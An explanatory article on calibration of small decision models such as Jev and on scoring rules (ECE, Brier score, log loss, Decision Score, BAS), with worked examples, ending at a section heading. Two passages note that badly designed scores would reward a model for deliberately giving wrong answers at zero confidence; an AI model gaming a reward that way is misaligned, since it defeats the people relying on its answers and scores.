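# Calibration and benchmark scores of small classifiers: what they show about reliability on unfamiliar inputs

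## Small classifiers, confidence and calibration

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories fixed in advance. A bank may use one to route customers' messages to the right team, and a forum may use one to separate abuse from ordinary talk. Most classifiers also return a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the category is right. If the number is above some cut-off, the bank's software sends the message straight to the team; if it is below, a person checks the message first. This works well only if the probabilities are accurate. Buyers can consult benchmarks, which are collections of test questions with known answers, and several benchmarks now score the probabilities as well as the answers.

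The simplest text classifiers are linear models, which count the words in a message, multiply each count by a weight learned from labelled examples, and add up the products to get one score per category. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example complaint "I was charged twice for my subscription. I need a refund today." In a linear model, the words "charged" and "refund" would raise the score for the billing team, and the order of the words would make no difference. An encoder does take word order into account. It is a neural network that reads a whole text at once and condenses it into a list of numbers, from which a final layer computes the scores. The best-known encoder is Google's BERT, released in 2018. Its two standard versions have about 110 million and 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Developers still publish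 models of about that size, such as davanstrien's *ultrabert-380m-curation*, which has 0.4 billion parameters and is meant for curating text datasets.

Decision models are mostly larger, often with a few billion parameters. A decision model picks from options fixed in advance and returns a probability for each, without writing text. This takes one pass through the network, whereas a chat model needs a pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the usual delay as half a second to five seconds for a chat model and 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialised one, though the gap depends heavily on hardware and input length. Decision models are small compared with frontier language models, but "small" has no firm upper limit. Microsoft's decision model has nine billion parameters, and OpenAI builds its decision service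 on a general language model, GPT-6 Luna.

### Jev and the models that followed

The current wave began on 14 September 2026, when the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) presented it as the first "System One model", a name that echoes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Almeida, who founded TypeSafe after working on instruction-following at OpenAI, reported response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of 4.2 cents per million input tokens, with free output. He also wrote that Jev cannot hallucinate, but this means only that it cannot return an answer from outside the list it chooses from, and it can still choose the wrong answer.

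TypeSafe promised "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with every answer in its launch post, and named its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, pointed out that the post uses larger models' predictions as its reference, rather than known correct answers, and reports no calibration measurements.

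A request to Jev contains a state, which is the text or data to judge, and a list of questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question: Choice picks an option from a list, Score places the state on a graded scale, and Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. The model evaluates each question separately against the same state, so one answer cannot influence another. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records a full exchange about a support ticket. The customer's third payout of the week has bounced with an error code, two contractors are waiting for their money by Friday, and the company's status page shows no fault.

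| Question | Type | Jev's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this: billing, technical, account or sales? | Choice | billing, 0.97 |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | Noul | yes, 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer (calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated, angry)? | Score | frustrated, 0.66; expected level 2.34 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Noul | no, 0.93 |

The reply took 0.45 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general language model from Google, took 1.38 seconds to answer the same questions in prose. The expected level is the average of the four levels, weighted by their probabilities. If calm counts as 0 and angry as 3, a value of 2.34 means that practically all of the remaining 0.34 probability was on "angry", which you can't see from the label "frustrated" alone.

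Competitors arrived within weeks, and most copied the format. OpenAI announced a Decisions API (an interface through which other software calls a model) at its developer conference at the end of September. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, found the same three question types as in Jev, but OpenAI's version accepts images and has a different price, 10 cents per million input tokens. Willison asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and the API returned a one-line record with the probability 0.0. OpenAI opened the service to all developers on 22 October. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its purpose as "questions with bounded answers".

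Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 on 9 October. Smith (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that the company built it by further training Qwen3.5-9B, a model anyone can download, and set the same price as Jev's. PyTorchKR (2026) notes in *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* that the request format also matches Jev's, down to the last part of the web address. Microsoft introduced a successor, Decision-1.1, on 18 November (Microsoft, 2026).

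Liquid AI's d1-3B is small enough to run on a user's own machine. Liquid AI intends it for tasks such as routing and moderation, but in *One day, one feature*, k33g (2026) used it to choose the best spell for a wizard in Dungeons & Dragons. Other decision models include Clef, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, which Zinner (2026) names in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*. In *微软新模型底座是阿里Qwen，超六成决策模型都基于Qwen开发*, the journalist 董 also names Cloudflare and the software firm H2O.ai, and reports that 84 of 129 open decision-model projects on the sharing site Hugging Face build on Alibaba's Qwen models.

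### One ticket, from raw scores to a decision

TypeSafe has not given outside testers access to Jev's internals. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model on patient records, could therefore study only its inputs and outputs. But classifiers commonly end with the softmax function, which the payout ticket example can illustrate.

Suppose that a classifier's last layer gives the ticket these raw scores: 5.0 for billing, 1.0 for technical, 0.2 for account and −0.5 for sales. (The scores are invented, to match the recorded 0.97.) Softmax raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

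pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The powers are 148.4, 2.7, 1.2 and 0.6, which add up to about 153. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.970, 0.018, 0.008 and 0.004. The confidence of the answer is the largest of these, the probability that the classifier assigns to the option it chose. Only the differences between the raw scores matter, so subtracting 10 from all four leaves the probabilities unchanged.

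Suppose the company's software uses a threshold of 0.90. The ticket's top probability is above that, so the software sends the ticket to billing without anyone reading it. Had the scores been closer together, at 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −0.5, the probabilities would have been 0.54, 0.33, 0.09 and 0.04, and the software would have passed the ticket to a person or a stronger model, which is called deferral. Companies use deferral in practice. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes a manager at Box, a document-storage company, who describes sending "lower-confidence cases to reviewers" after a trial on 30 insurance certificates.

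The ticket also shows where deferral fails. It contains an error code and a complaint about the status page, and the request describes the technical team as handling bugs and error messages. If the payouts bounced because of a bug, "billing, 0.97" is wrong, but the threshold doesn't catch the mistake because the score is above 0.90. A score of 0.54 would have sent the ticket to a reviewer, who could have corrected it in a minute or two. Instead, nobody notices the mistake until the customer writes again or Friday arrives.

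Raising the threshold to 0.98 would catch this ticket, but it would also send many correctly sorted ones to reviewers. Sometimes no higher threshold would catch the errors. Islam ran Jev on 1,232 messages from Banking77, a public collection of questions to a bank in 77 categories. Jev returned a confidence of 1.0 for 41% of them, and 97.5% of those answers were right. This is a good result, but about a dozen wrong answers also had a confidence of 1.0, so no threshold can separate them from the right ones. For 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0, so using its second choice would not have helped either.

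Low confidence differs from an answer such as "insufficient information", an option He and colleagues gave Jev when they asked whether patients met the conditions of clinical trials. If a model chooses that option with a confidence of 0.95, the record very probably lacks the fact in question. With a confidence of 0.40 in "condition met", the fact may well be in the record, but the model's probability is spread over several readings of it.

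### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated, over a given set of inputs, when its stated probabilities agree with how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every value of p

When a classifier is calibrated, 80% of its answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) states the condition for a single named class, using the example of a spam filter. About 70% of the emails that the filter gives a spam probability of 0.7 should be spam. The formula above concerns whichever option the model chose, so the two conditions differ slightly when there are more than two options. Both conditions apply to a collection of answers, because a single answer at 0.8 is either right or wrong.

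Real test sets rarely contain many answers with the same confidence, so a tester groups answers with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The following example uses twenty invented answers.

| Range | Confidence of each answer | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.52, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58 | 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
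| 0.6–0.8 | 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.70 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.82, 0.85, 0.86, 0.88, 0.89 | 0.86 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.94, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.97 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | −0.14 |

A reliability diagram plots these groups as points, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the point for the lowest group (0.55 across, 0.75 up) is well above the diagonal, which indicates underconfidence, because the model was right more often than its probabilities implied. The other three points are below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, because confidence exceeds accuracy.

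The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence, with each group b weighted by its share of the N answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

For the table, this gives an ECE of (4 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.06 + 6 × 0.137) / 20, or 0.121. Putting all twenty answers into a single group would lower the ECE to 0.041, the difference between the mean confidence of 0.791 and the accuracy of 0.75, because the underconfident group would offset part of the overconfidence elsewhere. The number of answers also affects the result. In the top group, one more or one fewer correct answer changes the accuracy by 17 points, and even a perfectly calibrated model would rarely have an ECE of zero on a test this small.

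In Islam's figures, Jev's accuracy on the bank messages was 79.5% and its mean confidence was 88.1%, a difference of 8.6 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) was also 0.086. The two can match only if all the confidence groups err in the same direction, so Jev was overconfident along practically the whole scale. It was most overconfident in the middle, where answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 44% of the time.

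### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose that 40 of every 100 tickets belong to billing, and a program labels every ticket "billing" with a confidence of 0.40. It is right 40% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy, but it doesn't sort the tickets or pick out the ones that need a second look.

A classifier can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. Suppose a program sorts 95 of 100 tickets correctly but assigns each a confidence of 0.60. Its confidence is 35 percentage points too low, and because every ticket gets the same score, the scores don't help find the five mistakes.

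The remaining quality is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence. A program might get only half the tickets right, with a confidence of 0.99 on every right answer and 0.97 on every wrong one. It would be inaccurate and very badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.98 would separate all its right answers from its wrong ones. Testers often measure ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. This program would score 1.0, while the two programs with constant confidence score 0.5, no better than chance.

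Real models also differ in these ways, though less sharply. PyTorchKR reports that in Microsoft's own tests on 36 benchmarks, Decision-1 ranked first in accuracy, with 83.5%, but third in calibration. Which quality matters more depends on the use. A team that can review a tenth of its tickets and wants to pick the most doubtful ones needs only good ranking, but software that weighs the harm of a wrong payment against the harm of a delay needs accurate probabilities.

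### Correcting and using the probabilities

The most common fix for bad calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. With T = 2, the confidence in "billing" on the payout ticket drops from 0.97 to 0.78, and the ticket now goes to a person. Scaling doesn't change the order of the options, so the accuracy stays the same. An engineer picks the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall on a set of labelled examples. Customers who see only the probabilities can get the same effect by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

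Islam fitted a temperature to 50 labelled messages and measured the ECE on other messages from the same collection. Over repeated random splits, the median ECE fell from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels it was 0.058, hardly any better, which makes sense when there is only one number to fit. Because it fits only one number, the method suits a model that is overconfident throughout. It would do much less for the twenty invented answers above, where the lowest group needs higher probabilities and the rest need lower ones. It also cannot change a probability of 0.

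Selective prediction means having a model answer only the cases where its confidence is highest and measuring its accuracy on those. Of the twenty invented answers, 15 are right (75%). Of the 11 with confidence above 0.8, 9 are right (82%), and of the 6 above 0.9, 5 are right (83%). Testers report both the accuracy and the coverage, which is the share of cases the model still answers. Islam found that 58 to 60% of the bank messages could skip human review with a target of 95% accuracy on those messages.

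Anyone who sets a threshold should check which number it applies to. Some providers return a rescaled confidence alongside the probabilities. For Jev, He and colleagues give the documented formula, where K is the number of options:

c = (max p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

On this scale, 0 means the probability is spread evenly over the options and 1 means certainty. A probability of 0.8 becomes 0.6 with two options, 0.73 with four, and about 0.80 with the 77 categories of the bank messages. A threshold of 0.9 on the rescaled figure therefore requires a probability of 0.95 on a question with two options and 0.925 on one with four. If answers with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, the model is calibrated at that level. But on two-option questions, a tester who compares that accuracy with the rescaled figure of 0.6 will wrongly conclude that the model is badly underconfident.

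### Inputs unlike the test

Islam measured Jev on English-language questions to a bank. A company that sells furniture, or a bank whose customers write in Portuguese, has different inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or labels a model was tested on and those that occur in use. An unfamiliar input is of a kind that is rare or missing in the data used to train, calibrate or test the model. Either can occur without the other. If billing complaints double every January, the mix of tickets shifts even though each ticket is of a familiar kind. A single message about a product launched yesterday is unfamiliar even if the rest of the day's messages are routine. Different kinds of shift affect calibration differently.

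Softmax does not guard against unfamiliar inputs, because it divides a total probability of 1 among the listed options whatever the input is. A classifier that routes support messages will assign a job application to one of the teams unless the developer has added a "none of these" option. Because only the differences between raw scores matter, a message that scores low for every team can still get a probability of 0.97 for one of them if the other scores are far enough below it. High confidence means that one option scored well above the rest, which is not evidence that the training data included similar messages.

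A benchmark can measure a model's accuracy, calibration and ranking with some precision on its own questions, whose answers are known. Users will mostly apply the model to other inputs without knowing the right answers. What does a benchmark score that includes confidence show about the model's reliability on inputs unlike the benchmark's?

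## The mathematics of scoring confidence

A scoring rule assigns points to a stated confidence based on the outcome. Let p be the confidence a classifier states, q the true chance that its answer is right, and c the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (This c is not the rescaled confidence that Jev returns.) Like calibration, q has meaning only over many answers. If a classifier gets 70 of every 100 tickets of the same kind right, q is 0.7. A developer who wants the best score will have the classifier state the p that earns the most points on average. If that p differs from q, the rule encourages stating a confidence that differs from the true chance of being right.

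### Rules that pay for certainty

The most obvious rule adds p points for a right answer and takes away p points for a wrong one. On average it gives

qp − (1 − q)p = p(2q − 1)

points, which is a straight line in p. If q is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.12 points on average and stating 1.0 earns 0.20. For any q above 0.5 the line slopes upward and the best report is complete certainty. For any q below 0.5 the best report is 0. A classifier that maximises this score will never state 0.6.

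The average distance between confidence and outcome, |p − c|, has the same fault, although it looks more like a measure of honesty. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q). A classifier that is right 70% of the time and states 0.7 has an average distance of 0.42, and it could cut this to 0.30 by always stating 1.0. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the confidence of chat models, uses this quantity in one example as an "unbinned calibration error", even though a perfectly calibrated classifier can score worse on it than one that always states 1.0.

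Expected accuracy is q whatever confidence p the classifier states, so accuracy neither rewards nor penalizes overconfidence. It is also the measure researchers use most. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, more than half the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, and proper scoring rules were rare at all three.

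### What expected calibration error leaves out

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the classifier's probabilities, but a classifier can bring it to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every input. A program that labels every ticket "billing" with a confidence of 0.40 has an ECE of zero if 40% of the tickets are about billing.

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, note that researchers usually sort answers into 10, 15 or 20 groups but have not agreed on the number, or on whether the groups should span equal ranges of confidence or hold equal numbers of answers. These choices can change the result drastically. Chance also adds error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8, its accuracy on them will differ from 80% by about 3 percentage points on average. With 25 answers, the average gap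 is more than 6 points. ECE adds up the gaps without their signs, so these chance gaps accumulate instead of cancelling. This is one reason why, as *V-ECE* (2026) puts it, the measure "tends to overestimate calibration error".

Kängsepp and colleagues prove that computing ECE amounts to fitting a jagged line that rises at 45 degrees within each group and jumps between groups. If a tester fits this line to the test answers by least squares, its average distance from the diagonal is exactly the ECE. With more groups, the line can follow noise more closely, so Kängsepp and colleagues choose the number of groups by cross-validation. They fit lines with different numbers of groups to part of the answers and keep the number that best predicts the rest.

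Taking the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy also hides the direction of the error, which an engineer needs to know before raising or lowering the temperature. Averaging the signed gaps over all answers is no better, because opposite errors cancel. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an overall gap of only 2.7 points for Laya, a decision model. But on the multiple-choice questions with the longest lists of options, 240 of 270 answers had a confidence above 0.8. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 23 points for those answers, and a threshold of 0.9 would not have excluded them.

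ECE also treats a gap of 5 points the same way wherever it occurs. At a confidence of 0.55, an overconfident classifier with that gap is wrong 50% of the time instead of 45%. At 0.95, it is wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%, which is twice as many errors as its confidence implies. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes judging each gap relative to 1 − p, the error rate implied by a confidence of p. Its Calibrated Size Ratio gives every wrong answer a weight of 1/(1 − p) and every right answer a weight of 0, then averages the weights. For a calibrated classifier, the expected result is 1. In a test of N questions, one wrong answer at a confidence of 0.999 adds 1,000/N to the ratio but can change the ECE by at most 1/N.

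They tried the ratio on fifteen datasets with XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. The raw confidences gave an average ratio of 1.12. They then recalibrated the confidences with isotonic regression, which replaces each one with the share of correct answers at similar confidences in a calibration set while preserving their order. The average ratio rose to about 326,000, because isotonic regression assigns a probability of exactly 1 to any top group with no errors in the calibration set, and some answers in those groups are wrong in the test set. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, gave 0.90. The ratio is undefined for a wrong answer stated at exactly 1.0, and Islam found about a dozen such answers from Jev. A classifier can lower its ratio simply by understating its confidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues also warn that a safe result may mislead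 once the inputs change.

### The Brier score and log loss

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. For one answer it is (p − c)², and for a test it is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Squaring makes all the difference. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not contain p, so the classifier's stated confidence cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The classifier therefore gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Here q is the chance of being right on the test questions. If the classifier is right less often on a company's own inputs, the confidence that was best on the test is no longer best there.

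Log loss is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is also proper, because the slope of its expected value, (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, is zero only at p = q. The Brier score for one confident error is at most 1, but log loss has no upper limit. A wrong answer stated at 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6, one at 0.999 has a loss of 6.9, and one at 1.0 has an infinite loss.

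A tester can split the Brier score into three parts. Group the answers by confidence, and let n_k be the number of answers in group k, p_k their confidence, a_k their accuracy, N the total number and a the overall accuracy. If all the answers in a group have the same confidence,

Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first sum measures calibration and is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every group. The second, called resolution, is large when accuracy differs widely between groups, meaning that confidence separates good answers from doubtful ones. Higher resolution improves the score by lowering it. The last part, uncertainty, depends only on the overall accuracy.

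If each of the twenty invented answers that illustrated ECE is given its group's mean confidence, the calibration term is 0.017, the resolution 0.008 and the uncertainty 0.1875, which makes a Brier score of 0.196. A program that gave the same answers but stated 0.75 every time would score 0.1875, which is better. The classifier's confidence carries some information, but its miscalibration raises the score by more than that information lowers it. After perfect recalibration, the classifier would score 0.179, better than the constant program. ECE cannot be used for this comparison because it has no term for resolution and gives the constant program a perfect score of zero.

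### Deriving the Decision Score

A classifier that picks its own answer can exploit the Brier score. If it deliberately picks an answer it knows to be wrong and states a confidence of 0, its Brier score is perfect. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, avoids this in its Decision Score for decision models by adding a reward for being right. Each question scores

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

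A right answer scores between 50 and 100 and a wrong answer between 0 and 50, and more confidence moves the score further from 50. Labeling the payout ticket "billing" with 0.97 confidence scores 99.96 if the label is right and 2.96 if it is wrong.

Artificial Analysis describes the score as the average payoff, over all thresholds, of answering when the confidence is above the threshold and passing the question on otherwise. The formula follows if the payoffs are these: at threshold t, a right answer pays 2(1 − t), a wrong one pays −2t, and deferral pays nothing. At a threshold of 0.5, an error costs as much as a right answer earns. At 0.95 a right answer earns 0.1 and an error costs 1.9. The average payoff from answering is

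2q(1 − t) − 2(1 − q)t = 2(q − t)

so answering pays exactly when q is above t, as a sensible threshold requires.

A classifier that states p gets to answer at every threshold below p. Averaging over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 means adding up the payoffs from 0 to p. For a right answer the sum is

∫₀ᵖ 2(1 − t) dt = 2p − p² = 1 − (1 − p)²

and for a wrong one it is

−∫₀ᵖ 2t dt = −p²

Both are cases of c − (p − c)², with c = 1 in the first and c = 0 in the second. The expression ranges from −1 to 1, so adding 1 and multiplying by 50 converts it to the 0 to 100 scale.

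When a classifier states confidence p in answers that have a true chance q of being correct, its expected Decision Score is 50 × (1 + q² − (p − q)²). This is highest at p = q, so the rule does not reward overconfidence on average. The maximum, 50 × (1 + q²), rises with q, so the best policy is to pick the likeliest answer and state its true probability.

### The same formula as a training reward

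Developers can use this expression to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a model to earn more reward. For models that reason before answering, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This measures only accuracy, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) presents RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, in which the model states its confidence along with its answer and the reward is c − (p − c)². Roitman gives a version with adjustable weights on correctness and calibration, which equals the Decision Score divided by 100 when the weights are equal. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

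Damani and colleagues prove that the average reward is highest when a model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its true probability of being correct. The same holds for other proper rules if they are bounded and correctness has enough weight. Log loss does not qualify because it is unbounded. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. With a reward of 1 for correctness minus the log loss, stating a confidence of 0.5 earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, earns 0, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

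In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. On questions of the same kind, the model's ECE was 0.37 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% with the ordinary reward and 62.1% with RLCR). On six other collections not used in training, the average ECE was 0.46 with the ordinary reward, 0.21 with RLCR and 0.40 for the untrained model. RLCR thus helped on unfamiliar questions too, but the remaining calibration error was seven times as large as on familiar ones. Roitman describes RLCR as an incentive for calibration, "not a guarantee", and advises developers to check the result on data kept out of training.

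### The price of false certainty

Stating p when the true chance is q lowers the Decision Score by 50(p − q)² points out of 100. A classifier that always states 1.0 therefore loses 4.5 points if it is right 70% of the time, 0.5 points at 90%, and 0.045 points at 97%. Its score equals its accuracy in percent, so at 97% accuracy it scores 97.000, while a classifier that gives the same answers but always states 0.97 scores 97.045.

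The penalty is so small because a false 1.0 changes what the software does only at thresholds between 0.97 and 1, which are 3% of the range, and the average loss at those thresholds is only 0.03. Multiplying the two gives 0.0009, or 0.045 points after scaling. One more right answer in about 2,000 questions would offset it. On a test of 1,500 questions, random variation in which questions are drawn gives such a classifier's score a standard error of about 0.44 points, about ten times the penalty.

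The penalty is larger if the classifier could have distinguished easy inputs from hard ones. Suppose it is always right on 90% of its inputs and right 70% of the time on the rest, which again gives 97% accuracy overall. Stating a confidence of 1.0 on every input then scores 0.45 points lower than stating 1.0 on the easy inputs and 0.7 on the hard ones. The score does penalize this kind of overconfidence, but only slightly when there are few hard inputs.

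Every proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for reporting honest probabilities, but different proper rules can rank two miscalibrated classifiers differently. The table compares three classifiers, each of which is right 97% of the time and states the same confidence on every input.

| Stated confidence | Decision Score (higher is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 96.800 | 0.171 |
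| 0.97 | 97.045 | 0.135 |
| 0.999 | 97.003 | 0.208 |

The calibrated classifier scores best on both the Decision Score and log loss. The Decision Score ranks the overconfident classifier second, because 0.999 is closer to 0.97 than 0.90 is, while log loss ranks the underconfident one second. A leaderboard that uses the Decision Score can therefore rank an overconfident model above an underconfident one with the same answers, even though the Decision Score is a proper scoring rule.

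### Which thresholds should count

If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those above 0.95 get a twentieth of the weight. Half the weight goes to thresholds below 0.5, where the software acts on answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. On a yes-or-no question, the confidence in the chosen answer cannot fall below 0.5, so no model defers at those thresholds.

Artificial Analysis gives no data on the thresholds that companies use, but the consequences of errors suggest what many of those thresholds should be. At threshold t, one error cancels the gain from t/(1 − t) right answers, which is 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. Suppose reading a support ticket takes an employee two minutes, and correcting the mistake when a ticket goes to the wrong team takes an hour. Sending a ticket on unread then saves time on average only if the chance of an error is below 2 in 60, so the threshold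 should be about 0.967. It can easily need to be higher when an error means a wrong payment or a missed safety report.

False certainty matters much more within that range. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0.95 and 1, with the same payoffs as before, a classifier that is right 97% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.97 earns an average of 0.008 per question, out of a possible 0.05. An equally accurate classifier that always gives a confidence of 1.0 loses an average of 0.010, so its users would do better to send every case to a person. The full Decision Score separates the two classifiers by 0.045 points out of 100.

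A tester who knows roughly which thresholds matter can average over those alone. Flores and colleagues show that this takes little extra work for the Brier score. The tester raises every probability below the chosen range to its lower end, lowers every probability above the range to its upper end, and computes the Brier score. The tester then subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same treatment and divides by the width of the range. Flores and colleagues tried this on models that estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer. Medical guidelines suggest different risk thresholds for offering the preventive drug tamoxifen, ranging from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to a threshold of 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the rest. Averaged over thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best score, with about 18% less loss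 than the others.

The restricted rule is still proper, but an honest report is no longer the only one with the best expected score, because all probabilities beyond the same end of the range score alike. If the range stops at 0.99, a classifier whose estimate is 0.995 can report 1.0 without lowering its score. The method also assumes that the base rate will be the same in use as in the test. Finally, the user has to choose the range, and a public benchmark with many kinds of users cannot choose one that suits them all.

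The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas Flores and colleagues show that log loss gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)). This is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, 21 at 0.95 and 101 at 0.99. The range from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore gets about as much total weight as the range from 0.9 to 0.99, which is ten times as wide. The weighting is symmetrical around 0.5, so thresholds near 0 are weighted as heavily as those near 1.

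The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) of Wu and colleagues gives the most weight to high confidence levels. It also averages over decisions to answer or abstain, but a right answer always scores 1 and a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t). Integrating these scores over t from 0 to p gives p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. The expected score is p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope, 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, so BAS is proper. The three classifiers in the table score 0.831, 0.865 and 0.792, so BAS, like log loss, ranks the overconfident one last.

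BAS and the Decision Score both spread their thresholds evenly, but they disagree because they measure payoffs in different units. In BAS, a right answer is worth the same at every threshold. In the Decision Score, it is worth 2(1 − t), which falls to 0 as t approaches 1. Wu and colleagues allow users to weight the thresholds in BAS, and a weight of 2(1 − t) turns it into the Decision Score, c − (p − c)². Relative to BAS, the Decision Score therefore gives the least weight to the thresholds at which an error does the most harm. An even average over thresholds is not neutral, because it depends on what the tester holds constant.

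Wu and colleagues tested twelve language models that stated their confidence in words. On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had nearly the same accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%) and ECE (0.681 and 0.688). Their scores on BAS, which has a sharper penalty, were −2.97 and −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with a confidence close to 1. Recalibration with isotonic regression raised Llama's BAS to 0.02. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.194, Llama's accuracy, would earn about the same score, so recalibration removed the false certainty but hardly improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

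BAS also penalizes excessive caution less than log loss does. Suppose a model gives one right answer and one wrong one. Whether it states 0.999 for both or 0.001 for both, its log loss is 3.45, and its Decision Score doesn't change either. BAS gives −2.45 for the first pair and almost exactly 0 for the second, since a model that always abstains does no damage. In the BAS paper's tests, however, BAS and log loss were highly correlated, because the language models erred almost entirely on the side of overconfidence. For models like these, log loss provides most of the same information and is easier to find in standard software.

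Both measures become unstable near certainty. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate AI agents, notes that one failed attempt with near-certain confidence "can dominate the score". If the answer key contains a mistake, a model that is certain of the correct answer receives the full penalty. A wrong answer given with a confidence of exactly 1.0 has no finite score, so testers cap confidence. Wu and colleagues set the cap at 0.9999, which makes the worst possible BAS for one answer −8.2. A cap of 0.999999 would make it −12.8.

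The cap would matter a lot for Jev. Islam found that Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0 on 6.2% of the bank messages. If a tester computes log loss from the probability of the correct category and replaces each 0 with 0.0001, those messages alone add 0.57 to the average; if the replacement is 0.000001, they add 0.86. The choice of replacement would therefore change the result by 0.29, about four times the difference in log loss between the honest and the overconfident classifier in the table. The Brier score and the Decision Score need no cap, so their results are easier to compare between testers. Flores and colleagues' restricted range also works for log loss. A stated range such as 0.5 to 0.99 keeps most of the extra weight on high thresholds without letting a few answers determine the result.

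## How public leaderboards score confidence

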